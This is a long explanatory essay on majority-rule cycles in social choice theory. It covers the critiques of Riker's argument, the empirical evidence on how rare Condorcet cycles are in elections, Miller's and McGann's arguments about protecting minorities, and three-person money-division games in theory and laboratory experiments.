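Ingham gives the example of a country at war. One group's first choice is to escalate the war, and its second is to end it. Another group's first choice is to end the war, and its second is to continue as before. A third group's first choice is to continue as before, and its second is to escalate. If any two groups make up a majority, then for every policy there is another that a majority prefers, so a government that wanted to follow the majority could not do so.

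Now suppose everyone ranks a fourth option, using nuclear weapons, last. The people still clearly reject it, despite the cycle among the other three. Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* similarly questions whether cycles give anyone a reason to doubt that the minimum wage is popular. Cycles also can't arise on a question with only two answers.

A defender of Riker could answer that real policies have many dimensions, and that by McKelvey's theorem almost all of them belong to one large cycle. This is a good reply to the claim that cycles affect only a few options. But two options in the same cycle can still have a clear order. In the town's budget votes, (6, 5) and (8, 1) belong to the same cycle, yet all three voters prefer (6, 5).

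Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn, in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986), and Albert Weale, in *Social Choice versus Populism?* (1984), disputed Riker's inference that unstable results are meaningless. A result is unstable if some majority would replace it with something else, but it may still reveal a good deal about what people want, because it usually had to beat some alternatives to win. In a cycle, no option is best by majority preference, but each statement that a majority prefers one option to another remains true. Mackie adds that an agenda setter needs a good idea of people's preferences to manipulate them, so anyone who claims that manipulation is everywhere must admit that preferences are knowable.

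Dowding accepts more of Riker's case. He says that by "arbitrary" Riker meant that the result need not reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that it is random. On this reading, Riker shows that no voting method has a unique claim to represent the people. Dowding agrees, but says that at one level it is "ridiculous" to claim that votes tell us nothing about what people think.

### Removing officials

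Riker's alternative to populism was *liberalism*, the view that voters need only be able to remove officials. An official who fears losing office has a reason not to oppress people or waste their money. Riker called this power "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto", so he did not expect it to work every time. He relied mainly on constitutional limits inherited from the eighteenth century to prevent what he called populist excesses (Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day…*, 2013).

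Critics, including Coleman and Ferejohn, replied that Riker's liberalism also needs votes to be meaningful. If results have nothing to do with what voters think of an official, she has no reason to behave well, because she may lose her seat whatever she does. Dowding defends Riker by arguing that bad officials need only be somewhat more likely to lose than good ones. That is plausible, but it requires election results to contain information about voters' judgments, which is much of what Riker's critics wanted him to admit.

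Ingham presses the objection with an imaginary voting rule. After the count, officials roll a hundred dice, and the incumbent keeps her seat unless a challenger has won a majority and every die shows a six. Voters can remove her in principle, so the rule satisfies Riker's definition as he stated it. A better definition would require that any majority be able to remove her with certainty. But Ingham also imagines a country where only members of a privileged class stand for office, and all of them favour the same unpopular policies. Voters there can remove anyone they like and still cannot change any law. To explain what is missing, a theory has to refer to what citizens want, which Riker had tried to avoid.

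Ingham concludes that Riker had the implications of cycles backwards, because they undermine the theory of representative government more than the theory of direct democracy. In an assembly where citizens vote on laws themselves, any majority can block a proposal, whether or not its members' preferences form part of a cycle. Ingham compares this to driving a car, where the driver controls the route even if she cannot decide where to go. Citizens who rely on representatives are more like a taxi passenger, who controls the route only if the driver takes her where she wants to go. If they have no coherent wishes, their representatives cannot follow them. Ingham grants that this shows only that direct control is a coherent idea, not that it is a good way to govern.

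### Several majorities in control at once

In later work, Ingham tries to explain how citizens can control their representatives without assuming that the people have a single will. In *Social Choice and Popular Control*, Ingham (2016) formally defines control so that majorities can have it even when every policy loses to some other policy. His model includes politicians who only move money from some citizens to others. In *Rule by Multiple Majorities*, Ingham (2018) argues that several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time.

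The taxi passenger shows how this is possible. She has control because the driver would have gone elsewhere if she had wanted to. Suppose, similarly, that the town's officials would make any change that two of the three voters jointly demanded. Each pair then has power over the budget, although no budget satisfies every pair. Any two pairs share a voter, so one pair cannot jointly demand more for schools while another jointly demands less. The three pairs can still want changes that form a cycle, and then officials must disappoint one of them. Ingham's theory therefore explains how people could have some control despite the cycle.

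The theory can also describe what people would lose under a permanent majority. If officials respond to the same 55 percent on every question and would ignore any other majority that formed, only one majority has control. The 55 percent might not notice, because they keep getting what they want. They would find out only when some of them changed their minds and joined with people outside the group, and officials no longer responded.

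### Whether Arrow's theorem matters if cycles never occur

The most common reply to Riker is that cycles are rare in practice. In *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, Ingham (2018) argues that this reply misses part of the problem. Populists claim that an election result is legitimate only if the people consider it no worse than any other feasible result. Because this claim is about what makes results legitimate in general, it must have sensible implications in imaginary cases as well as real ones.

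Ingham imagines an election in which the campaign is fair, the voters are informed and decent, and nobody cheats, but majority preferences cycle. According to the populist principle, no candidate could be a legitimate winner. He finds this implausible, since everyone has done all that could be expected of them in a democracy. The example can test the principle even if such an election is unlikely, just as philosophers use the trolley problem to test moral principles.

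A populist might change the definition and say that the people prefer one candidate to another only when at least three-quarters of them do. But four voters can defeat that too:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Voter 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Voter 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Voter 4 | D | A | B | C |

Three of the four voters prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A. In general, if the people count as preferring one candidate to another only when at least a fraction *f* of voters do, and *f* is less than 1, cycles are possible once there are at least 1/(1 − *f*) candidates. The Borda count always gives a best candidate or a tie for best. But it violates independence, so the people's supposed preference between two candidates could change without any voter changing their mind about those two. Ingham doubts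 that a definition based on the Borda count still describes what we mean by the will of the people.

Ingham's argument succeeds against the claim that every legitimate result must express a popular will. The imaginary election doesn't refute a more modest populism, which holds that officials should follow the majority's will where there is one and otherwise use a fair procedure. He also accepts that how often cycles occur matters for worries about their practical effects, such as instability.

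### No majority will and no permanent majority

A majority will does not exist when no option is a Condorcet winner. This neither implies nor follows from the absence of a permanent majority, which concerns whether the same people keep winning.

There can be a permanent majority without a majority will. Suppose 60 percent of a country speak one language and win every vote on schools, policing and public jobs for decades. They disagree only about which of three cities should get a new stadium:

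| Share of the country | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | B | C |
| 20% | B | C | A |
| 20% | C | A | B |

The other 40 percent of the country split evenly on each pair of cities, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 60 to 40. No city is the majority's choice, and no complete government programme is a Condorcet winner, because 60 percent of the country would always prefer the same programme with a different city. By Miller's theorem, nobody wins every comparison, but the 60 percent bloc still wins on every other issue.

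There can also be a majority will without a permanent majority. In the earlier case, there are ten independent issues, each with a 60 percent majority. If everyone cares equally about all ten, the package of majority positions beats every other package, so the majority's will is clear. But only about 5 percent of people are in the majority on nine or more issues.

Even if Riker's argument succeeded completely, it would therefore not show that the majority shifts from one group to another. In the country with the stadium dispute, the majority could lack a coherent will and the minority would still lose every vote on its schools.

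## How often majorities cycle

Riker's argument and any argument from Miller's theorem against a permanent majority matter in practice only if majority preferences cycle fairly often. Researchers now have much better evidence on how often they do than Riker had in 1982.

### Cycles in preferences and cycles in votes

A group's majority preferences can cycle without its votes showing it. To expose a cycle among three options, people have to vote on all three pairs, and most procedures stop after two. Suppose a legislature votes first on whether to amend a bill, and then on whether to pass it. If majorities prefer the amended bill to the original, no bill to the amended bill, and the original to no bill, the amendment passes and then the bill fails. The members never vote between the original and no bill, so the cycle doesn't show. Ordinary elections reveal even less, since each voter marks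 only one name. The lack of visible cycles in most legislatures' votes is therefore weak evidence against preference cycles.

Policy can also go back and forth without a preference cycle. Britain nationalised its steel industry in 1951, began selling it back in 1953, nationalised most of it again in 1967 and privatised it again in 1988. These reversals came from changes in government and opinion, since no cycle was possible with only two options, public and private ownership.

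### If every ranking were equally likely

To estimate how often preferences cycle, researchers need people's full rankings or an assumption about them. The standard assumption is *impartial culture*, under which each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, of which 12 (5.6 percent) form a cycle. In a very large electorate, the chance of having no Condorcet winner is about 9 percent with three options, 25 percent with five and 49 percent with ten. *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* (2026) proves that, for an odd number of voters, adding two voters or one option always makes a Condorcet winner less likely.

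Cycles look common in these figures because the figures assume impartial culture, under which each voter is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. Chance then decides every contest, and the results sometimes form a cycle. If voters lean even slightly one way, chance matters little in a large electorate. When each of a million voters has a 51 percent chance of preferring A to B, A is practically certain to beat B. Ilia Tsetlin, Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman showed in 2003 that, with three options and a very large electorate, any departure from impartial culture makes cycles less likely, unless the underlying preferences cycle.

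Real voters strongly favor some options over others. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) tested whether voters ranked 1,429 parties and candidates as if at random, and rejected that hypothesis for all but seven.

### Single-peaked preferences

Majorities cannot cycle if everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*. This means that the options can be put in one left-to-right order, the same for everyone, so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The five legislators had single-peaked preferences because each wanted a capital gains tax rate close to their own favourite.

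With three options and no ties, preferences are single-peaked if nobody ranks the middle option last. This prevents a cycle. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The majority that prefers C to A and the majority that prefers A to B must share at least one voter, and that voter ranks B last. By the same reasoning, somebody ranks A last and somebody ranks C last. So if nobody ranks B last, there is no cycle, however strongly voters disagree about A and C.

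Some voters in a large electorate will always rank the middle option last, but rough agreement is usually enough to prevent a cycle. In the Dutch election of 2017, survey respondents placed the party D66 between GreenLeft and the conservative VVD, and about 80 percent of them ranked the three in a single-peaked way, meaning they did not put D66 last. D66 narrowly beat the VVD, by 342 to 327, and the VVD narrowly beat GreenLeft, by 376 to 368. If D66 kept its lead over GreenLeft, a cycle would require both of these close results to reverse together. Only about 5 percent of respondents had the ranking that pushes both results that way, with GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last. When Barbaro and Kurella redrew the sample repeatedly, there was nearly always still a Condorcet winner.

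### Counting cycles among candidates

In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen reviewed published studies covering 265 elections and found cycles in 25 of them, or about 9 percent. The rate for elections in general may be lower, because a researcher who finds a cycle has more reason to publish. Van Deemen thought the question was still unsettled, largely for lack of reliable data.

Some older evidence already suggested that cycles were rare. In *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Cycle?*, Feld and Grofman (1992) studied 36 elections held by professional associations, unions and non-profit organisations in England and Ireland, and found a Condorcet winner in all of them.

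Ranked ballots from public elections now provide a much larger sample. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and in every Australian state election in its data. The two American exceptions were elections for a Minneapolis council seat in 2021 and an Oakland school board seat in 2022.

These totals include many elections in which one candidate won more than half of the first choices and so automatically beat every rival. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) excludes such elections, which leaves 182 in its database. Two cycles among those 182 would still be only about 1 percent. Few elections have three strong candidates, and *The Australian Vote* (2025) notes that real three-way contests are much less common than its model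 implies.

Barbaro and Kurella studied 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. They used surveys in which more than 420,000 people rated parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale, and turned each person's ratings into a ranking. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. Only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, had such a cycle, and it disappeared when they adjusted the sample for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including those far from winning, and found cycles in 5 of 8,099.

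The surveys have some weaknesses. Equal ratings count as indifference, although a person might have a slight preference, and Barbaro and Kurella put unrated parties at the bottom of each respondent's ranking. They tried other ways of handling both problems and still found almost no cycles. They also had to leave out most American presidential elections, because the surveys had asked about only two candidates.

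Researchers have found a few probable exceptions elsewhere. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a cycle in a poll of Danish voters about who should be prime minister. Barbaro and Kurella think earlier research probably identified cycles in the Danish national election of 1994 and the American one of 2016.

Cycles appear more often outside national politics. In *BallotRank*'s data from a free online voting service, only 74 percent of 22,309 polls had a Condorcet winner (an option that beats every other head to head), although some of the rest may have been ties. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined rankings from many sources, including Formula 1 races, and found a Condorcet winner in 86 percent of cases and an option that at least tied with every other in a further 8 percent. For rankings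 of cities, the figures were 37 and 28 percent, so about a third had neither. Cycles therefore seem to be rare in elections because of how political opinion is organised, and they may not be rare in other kinds of choice.

### Packages that no party offers

Nearly all of these studies are about candidates and parties, while the arguments of Downs, Miller and Riker are also about policies. Barbaro and Kurella's surveys covered at most nine parties per election, far fewer than the possible packages of policy positions, so a party that beats all its rivals might still lose to a package that no party offered.

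The town with the theatre and the bus route had this problem. If a survey had offered only three options (close both services, keep only the bus, or keep only the theatre), "close both" would have been the Condorcet winner. The cycle appears only when somebody proposes keeping both.

This may help to explain one of Barbaro and Kurella's more surprising results. They needed three dimensions to describe voters' ratings of the parties in 49 percent of the elections and two in another 34 percent, so a single left-right scale was usually not enough. With more than one dimension, there is usually no Condorcet winner among all possible positions, as in the town's votes on schools and roads, but there may well be one among the few positions that parties actually take.

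The surveys also provide little evidence about dividing money, where a majority can nearly always agree to take a larger share from everyone else. Low rates of cycling among candidates are therefore a poor guide to how often majorities would cycle over budgets.

### Riker's historical cases

Riker had no surveys for most of his examples, so he inferred people's rankings from votes, speeches and party loyalties. Gerry Mackie re-examined these cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that Riker's interpretations rest on mistakes of fact or analysis.

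One case is a 1956 bill to give federal money to schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House of Representatives adopted the amendment by 225 to 192, then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194. Riker inferred that the House would have passed the original bill, which would complete a cycle: the original bill beats passing nothing, passing nothing beats the amended bill, and the amended bill beats the original. But the House never voted on whether to pass the original bill. Mackie argues that it would probably have failed too, in which case passing nothing beat both versions and there was no cycle. John Gilmour came to a similar conclusion in a 2001 article.

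The Wilmot Proviso of 1846 would have banned slavery in any territory the United States acquired from Mexico. Its supporters attached it to a bill to give the president money for peace negotiations. Riker estimated how several groups in the House ranked the bill with the proviso, the bill without it and no bill, and concluded that the House's preferences cycled. Mackie disputes the estimates. The recorded votes don't show a cycle, because the House added the proviso and then passed the bill with it, so that version beat both alternatives. A cycle could have existed only if enough members voted against their real preferences.

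In the presidential election of 1860, Abraham Lincoln won about 40 percent of the popular vote, Stephen Douglas 29, John Breckinridge 18 and John Bell 13. Riker estimated that Douglas would have beaten Lincoln, Lincoln would have beaten Bell, and Bell would have beaten Douglas. The last result is doubtful because, even with all of Breckinridge's voters, Bell would have needed nearly half of Lincoln's to beat Douglas, and nobody recorded the second choices of Lincoln's voters. Mackie thinks more of them would have preferred Douglas, which would make Douglas the Condorcet winner. Alexander Tabarrok and Lee Spector asked historians to estimate the voters' rankings, and also found in 1999 that Douglas would probably have beaten each of his rivals.

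Riker's defenders can reply that Mackie's rankings are also reconstructions, and that if scholars still disagree about 1860, this supports Riker's claim that outsiders often cannot tell whether there is a cycle. This is a fair defense of his argument about the meaning of elections. But using cycles to show that no permanent majority exists requires evidence that they occurred, and uncertainty about old votes does not provide it.

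### The three-way choice over Brexit

Britain's departure from the European Union is a modern policy example, with polling on how people ranked the options. By late 2018 the main options were Prime Minister Theresa May's withdrawal deal, leaving with no deal, and remaining. In *Deal > Remain > No-deal > Deal*, Kaye (2019) warned that a referendum on all three might produce a cycle in which majorities preferred the deal to remaining, remaining to no deal, and no deal to the deal.

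A poll from the previous month suggests that it would not have. YouGov polled nearly 21,000 people, and only just over a quarter supported May's deal when all three options were available (JOE, 2018). When YouGov compared the options in pairs, Remain beat no deal by 52 to 48, and May's deal beat no deal by 65 to 35. Because no deal lost to both of the other options, the three could not form a cycle, whichever of the other two was ahead.

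The options also have a fairly natural order, with a deal in the middle. In another analysis, YouGov observed that leaving with a deal was often the least popular first choice but usually the closest to the median voter. A vote that counted only first choices would probably have eliminated the deal.

Parliament's behaviour looked more like a cycle, but its votes don't establish that there was one. The House of Commons rejected Theresa May's Brexit deal three times in early 2019, and on 27 March it also voted down all eight alternatives before it. Members voted for or against each option separately instead of choosing between pairs. If each member supports only their favourite, a parliament can reject every option even when one of them would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote.

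Tyson therefore had to infer how members ranked the three main outcomes from their votes on motions that expressed different degrees of support for each. Tyson also pointed out that if members' preferences did cycle, whoever controlled the procedure would have had considerable power, and the default outcome would have had an advantage.

### Whether discussion helps

If a shared ordering of the options prevents cycles, people might avoid cycles by talking until they recognise such an ordering. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, spend a weekend discussing the subject in small groups and questioning experts, and then answer the questionnaire again.

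The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity policy in Texas, the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic. For each issue, List and colleagues found the left-to-right order of the options that fitted the largest share of participants, and recorded that share.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
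| Low | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The rows are not fully comparable because the prominent issues had only three options, and with three options and no ties, some order always fits at least two-thirds of people. The changes within each row are more informative. The largest gain was on whether the towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property tax revenue, where the proportion rose from 52 to 80 percent. These options had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

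More participants came to see the options as lying along the same line, but agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell on average. On the ten issues where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, the share who saw the options along the same line rose by an average of 15 percentage points among participants who knew more at the end, and by 5 points among those who knew less. This suggests that participants were learning about the subject and not only copying politicians' views.

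In New Haven, half of the participants discussed revenue sharing first and half discussed the city's airport first. Each group made most or all of its gain on revenue sharing in the period when it discussed that topic, which is good evidence that the discussion caused the gain. But PoliSciData's *Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom* describes computational work by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy (2021) in which discussion did not always make group preferences more coherent.

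The Deliberative Polls also provide some of the few data on how often majorities cycle over policies. All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussions, counting options that tied with another. The discussions therefore had no cycles to remove, and at most they made future cycles less likely. Even without cycles, the Condorcet winner changed on eight issues after a weekend of discussion.

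### Different majorities behind one winner

In contests between parties or candidates, then, there is nearly always a Condorcet winner and hardly ever a cycle, so Miller's theorem can seldom rule out permanent winners. But this does not mean a permanent majority exists, because the Condorcet winner may change from one election to the next. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, the Social Democrats were Germany's Condorcet winner in 1998, 2002 and 2005, the Christian Democrats in 2009, 2013 and 2017, and the Social Democrats again in 2021.

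Even without a cycle, a party that wins every head-to-head comparison may have a different majority behind it each time. D66 was the Dutch Condorcet winner in 2010, 2017 and 2021, with only 7, 12 and 15 percent of the vote. A party in the middle can beat a left-wing rival with help from voters on the right, and a right-wing rival with help from voters on the left.

The Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, lost to every other party in head-to-head comparisons at all six Canadian elections in the data, from 1997 to 2019. Quebec has its own government, but a similar group without one could be a persistent minority in a country whose majority preferences never cycle.

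The case against a permanent majority therefore has to rest mainly on shifting coalitions, and so on how each country's divisions line up.

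## Whether instability protects losers

Cycles are rare among parties and candidates but likely when people choose among packages of policies or divide money. Riker thought this instability made majority decisions meaningless. In *Pluralism and Social Choice*, Miller argued that it may be useful, because people who lose today can expect another chance to win. If he is right, unstable majority preferences may protect a minority that has no veto and no guaranteed seats.

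### Miller's argument of 1983

Pluralists call a democracy stable if people keep accepting its rules, while social choice theorists call a choice stable if no majority would replace it with another. Miller noticed that the same pattern of preferences tends to produce the first kind of stability and prevent the second.

Suppose 60 percent of a country agree on every issue and the other 40 percent disagree with them on every issue. The majority's favourite package of policies beats every other package, so the choice is stable. But the 40 percent lose every vote and can expect to go on losing, which gives them little reason to support the system. If the country's divisions cut across each other instead, so that people who disagree on one issue often agree on another, outvoted groups may be able to form a coalition of minorities against whatever the government does. The choice is then unstable,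 but pluralists expect this kind of country to be peaceful.

The argument has three premises:

1. Cross-cutting divisions make majority preference likely to cycle.
2. In a cycle, some majority would replace any policy the government adopts, so people who lose under that policy may win later.
3. People who may win later are more willing to accept defeat now.

Miller concluded that unstable choices can help keep a democracy stable. He also doubted that a society should want its choices to be consistent in the way Arrow's transitivity condition requires.

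Earlier pluralists expected people to lose on one issue and win on another. Mackie (2009) explains in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* that Miller adds that someone who loses on an issue can hope to win on that same issue later, even if nobody's opinions change.

Other political scientists have defended the third premise without relying on cycles. Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that a defeated party obeys the result when its chances in later elections are worth more to it than an attempt to seize power. In *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy* (1997), Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory found from surveys in eleven European countries that losing parties' supporters were less satisfied with democracy than winners' supporters. The gap was smaller in countries whose institutions share power widely. This finding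 fits the premise only loosely, because shared power gives losers some influence now, whereas Miller's argument relies on their chance of winning later.

### Stable preferences, outcomes and systems

Arguments about whether majority rule is stable often confuse several questions. Grofman and Uhlaner (1985), in *Metapreferences and the Reasons for Stability in Social Choice*, distinguish six kinds of stability:

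1. **All options:** one of the possible options beats every other.
2. **Options on the ballot:** one of the options that people actually vote on beats the rest.
3. **New issues:** nobody can change the result by raising another issue, as Riker thought opponents of the Democrats did with slavery.
4. **Predictability:** results stay within a narrow range.
5. **Outcomes:** people accept a decision once they have made it and do not immediately try to overturn it.
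6. **The system:** people accept the basic rules.

Miller argues that instability of the first kind supports stability of the sixth. Grofman and Uhlaner think it can also support stability of the fifth. Someone who could join a majority against the present policy has to consider that her new partners might leave her for a better offer, and that another majority might then choose something she likes even less. She may therefore decide to leave the policy alone.

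Grofman and Uhlaner also describe reasons for accepting a decision other than the hope of winning later. People may want to avoid the trouble of reopening a question, stay on good terms with one another, or see fair procedure followed. In 1975, for example, Australia's Governor-General, Sir John Kerr, used his legal powers to dismiss the Labor prime minister, Gough Whitlam. Even some opponents who wanted Whitlam out of office thought that Kerr had broken the accepted rules.

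In Miller's account, losers accept the system because outcomes may change, but in Grofman and Uhlaner's, outcomes may stay the same because people are afraid to change them. A majority that would benefit from helping the losers might then exist for years without anyone organizing it.

### How much a loser gains from a cycle

Mackie objects that Miller cannot claim both that cycles give every minority a chance to win and that outcomes stay near the centre. If cycles run through all possible policies, any minority might get its way, including an extreme one that nearly everyone opposes. Mackie thinks such results would anger far more people than they reassured. But if voters look ahead and keep outcomes near the centre, as Miller argued in his work on the uncovered set, a minority far from the centre will not get its way. The evidence favours the second possibility. According to Mackie, William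 Bianco and colleagues (2006) found that 93 percent of outcomes in a range of voting experiments fell within the uncovered set, which is usually small and central.

A loser may also join a winning majority without gaining much. Mackie imagines five voters placed like the dots on the five-side of a die, each wanting a policy as close as possible to their own position. The voter in the centre can form a majority with any two of the other four, and all six of these possible majorities choose her favourite policy. A voter in the corner may be in the winning majority one year and out of it the next while the policy stays the same.

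Mackie's objection is strong against the hope that an extreme minority will win on its own issue. It is weaker for people slightly away from the centre, who could benefit from small changes, and for disputes over money, where even an equal division loses a vote to one that gives a majority more.

Miller's first premise has also become harder to defend. According to Mackie, Miller reasoned that cross-cutting divisions produce a wide variety of rankings, so a pluralist society resembles impartial culture. Assuming impartial culture greatly exaggerates how often majorities cycle. Mackie's simpler explanation for changes of government is that voters change their minds after recessions, wars and incompetent administration. Losers can then hope to win without any cycle, provided enough voters are willing to switch. Catholics in Northern Ireland had little reason for such hope while most Protestants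 ranked the border above other issues.

### McGann's case for simple majority rule

Constitutions often try to protect minorities by requiring more than a simple majority. The political scientist Anthony McGann, whose books include *The Logic of Democracy* (2006), argues that this is a mistake. Building on Miller, he claims that simple majority rule best protects the worst-off minority because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn.

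One of his examples has eight voters at three points of a triangle. Suppose they are councillors deciding where to build a hospital. Three live in town A, three in town B and two in town C, and each wants the hospital as close to home as possible.

| Votes required | Who can move the planned site | Where the site can get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two towns | Nowhere |
| 6 | Only A and B together | Anywhere on the line from A to B |
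| 7 | Only all three towns | Anywhere in the triangle |

If five votes are required, C's two councillors are as useful to A or B as the other town's three. If six are required, A and B need each other but neither needs C, so the stricter rule leaves the smallest group with no influence. If seven are required, C can block any change, which helps it only if the site is already close to C.

McGann also proves that requiring more votes to change an outcome can worsen, but never improve, the worst outcome a person may have to live with indefinitely. She may be stuck with any outcome that she could not overturn even with the help of everyone who would gain from a change. Requiring more votes makes none of these outcomes easier to overturn and may add others.

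He adds that the threat of being replaced encourages winners to include others. A party outside the government can offer its support to one of the governing parties and ask for very little in return, perhaps only the one policy it considers vital. Governing parties that want to stay in power therefore have a reason not to leave any party desperate enough to make such an offer.

The argument assumes that people choose the rule without knowing whether they will like existing policy. But a linguistic minority that already has its own schools would prefer a rule that makes the law hard to change. McGann replies that nobody writing a constitution can know what existing laws will do decades later, because courts reinterpret them and technology changes their effects. A privacy law written before computers, for instance, may protect people much less once computers are widespread. This uncertainty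 is a good reason to distrust permanent vetoes, but a minority facing an immediate threat may still reasonably want one.

His argument from cycling also depends on majorities that can divide. If five of the eight councillors lived in town A, they could build the hospital there without any other votes. The other three would have no one to win over and, under simple majority rule, nothing to bargain with.

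Even when a majority supports a change, someone has to be able to bring it to a vote. In June 2013 the US Senate passed an immigration bill by 68 votes to 32. Supporters believed that a majority of the House of Representatives would vote for it too, but the Speaker, John Boehner, never brought it to a vote. A majority of the House can force a vote by signing a petition, but members of the Speaker's party rarely defy their leaders by doing so. McGann's proof shows which outcomes a coalition could overturn if it got a vote, but under the House's rules it often doesn't get one.

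McGann cites as evidence the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and other small European democracies, where legislatures decide by simple majority, coalitions vary and politics is fairly consensual. These countries also elect their legislatures by proportional representation and consult opposition parties in committees, so it is hard to know how much majority rule contributes to this consensus.

Italy shows that coalitions can change constantly without letting everyone in. Its Communist Party won 34 percent of the vote in 1976, and governments relied on its support or abstention between 1976 and 1979, but it had no ministers from 1947 until it dissolved itself in 1991. Governments in that period lasted about a year on average, and the Christian Democrats took part in all of them, with changing partners. McGann does not count Italy as a case of simple majority rule, because opponents could obstruct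 bills and secret ballots made it difficult to enforce bargains. However, the Communists seem to have been excluded less because of those procedures than because other parties were unwilling to govern with them.

### Three people divide 100 units

A simple game shows the difference between the power to overturn an outcome and the likelihood that anyone will use it. Three people divide 100 units of money by majority vote, and each wants as much as possible. Every division loses to another, because any two people can take the third's money and share it. If the third has nothing, he can join one of the others and take money from the remaining person.

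| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | In favour of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 0 | |
| First vote | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1 and 3 |
| Second vote | 0 | 45 | 55 | 2 and 3 |
| Third vote | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

The votes form a cycle, so by the theorem in Miller's later paper nobody is a permanent loser. Person 3 is on the winning side in two of the three votes. But the group doesn't have to hold those votes. Persons 1 and 2 can agree to split the money equally and reject every other proposal every time they play. Person 3 then always gets nothing, even though majority preference is as unstable as it could be.

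McGann's proof does not rule this out. In this game, a person can find a partner to help overturn any division that gives him less than all 100 units. By McGann's measure, each person's worst case is therefore 100 units, but they can't all receive that much. The measure describes the changes that a person and a willing partner could make, so it is a poor guide to how much he will actually get.

### Why the partners stay together

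John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed this game in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Because every division loses to some other division, they looked for *stable sets* of divisions. A set is stable if no division in it beats another in it, and every division outside it loses to at least one inside.

One stable set contains the three divisions in which two people get 50 each and the third gets nothing. No majority prefers one of these to another, since one person gains, one loses and one gets 50 either way. Under any other division, at least two people get less than 50, so two of them would prefer to split the money equally between themselves.

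Von Neumann and Morgenstern called another kind of stable set *discriminatory*. It contains every division in which person 3 gets nothing, however the other two split the money. No majority prefers one of these divisions to another, because whatever person 1 gains, person 2 loses. If a division outside the set gives person 3 something, the other two can take it and share it. The set would also be stable if person 3 always received some fixed amount less than half the money. It is stable whichever person is the outsider, so custom or prejudice may decide who that is.

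The outsider can still make an offer. Suppose persons 1 and 2 have 50 units each, and person 3, who has nothing, proposes 60 for person 1 and 40 for himself. If person 1 accepts, person 2 has nothing and will want a new partner. Person 2 might win person 1 back with a better offer, which would leave person 3 with nothing again, or offer person 3 an equal split, which would leave person 1 with nothing. Person 1 may refuse the extra 10 units because accepting them puts the original 50 at risk.

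Suppose they play repeatedly, with a three in four chance of another round after each one, so that on average three more rounds follow. If persons 1 and 2 both stay loyal, person 1 can expect 50 units now and 150 later, or 200 in total. If person 1 accepts the offer of 60 and each pair is then equally likely to win every later round, person 1 can expect 60 units now and 100 later, or 160 in total. Even an offer of all 100 units would only match the 200 expected from staying loyal. The more rounds people expect to play together, the harder it is for the outsider to win over a partner.

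*Dynamic Coalitions* (Baron and Bowen 2013) models a legislature that divides money in every period, with the last division staying in force unless a majority votes for another. In the basic model, one coalition can last for the whole game. Everyone outside the coalition and some of its members could form a majority that would be better off immediately under a different division, but those members support the existing one anyway.

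### What players do in the laboratory

Battaglini and Palfrey (2011), in *The dynamics of distributive politics*, tested a game of this kind with students at Princeton. Groups of three divided 60 units in each round. Every player proposed a division, and a computer picked one at random for a vote against the previous round's division. The winning division set the players' earnings for that round and carried over to the next. In the simplest version, a die roll gave the game a three in four chance of continuing after each round. Players in this version could choose among only four divisions, and the experiment compared two such lists of four.

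| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 20 each | 20 each |
| Three unequal divisions | 30 each for two players, nothing for the third | 30 for one player, 15 each for the others |
| Condorcet winner | None | Equal division |
| Decisions that chose equal division | 24 of 291 (8%) | 136 of 215 (63%) |

Without a Condorcet winner, two of the three players shared all the money 92 percent of the time. The third could get a share if a different pair formed, but when either current partner proposed that two players share the money, they kept the same partner 76 percent of the time.

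Battaglini and Palfrey's theory predicted that players would choose between partners at random, which would give a pair a two in three chance of surviving each round. If players tossed a coin whenever a vote did not affect their own payment, the loyalty they showed in their proposals would raise that chance to about 75 percent. An outsider would then wait about four rounds on average to get back into a pair, which was also the expected length of a game.

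This is only modest evidence of loyalty, because players gave up nothing by keeping the same partner. With only four divisions allowed, an outsider could not offer anyone more than the 30 units they already had. Players also voted for the option that paid them more in the current round 96 percent of the time, which suggests that few would have turned down a better offer out of concern for the future.

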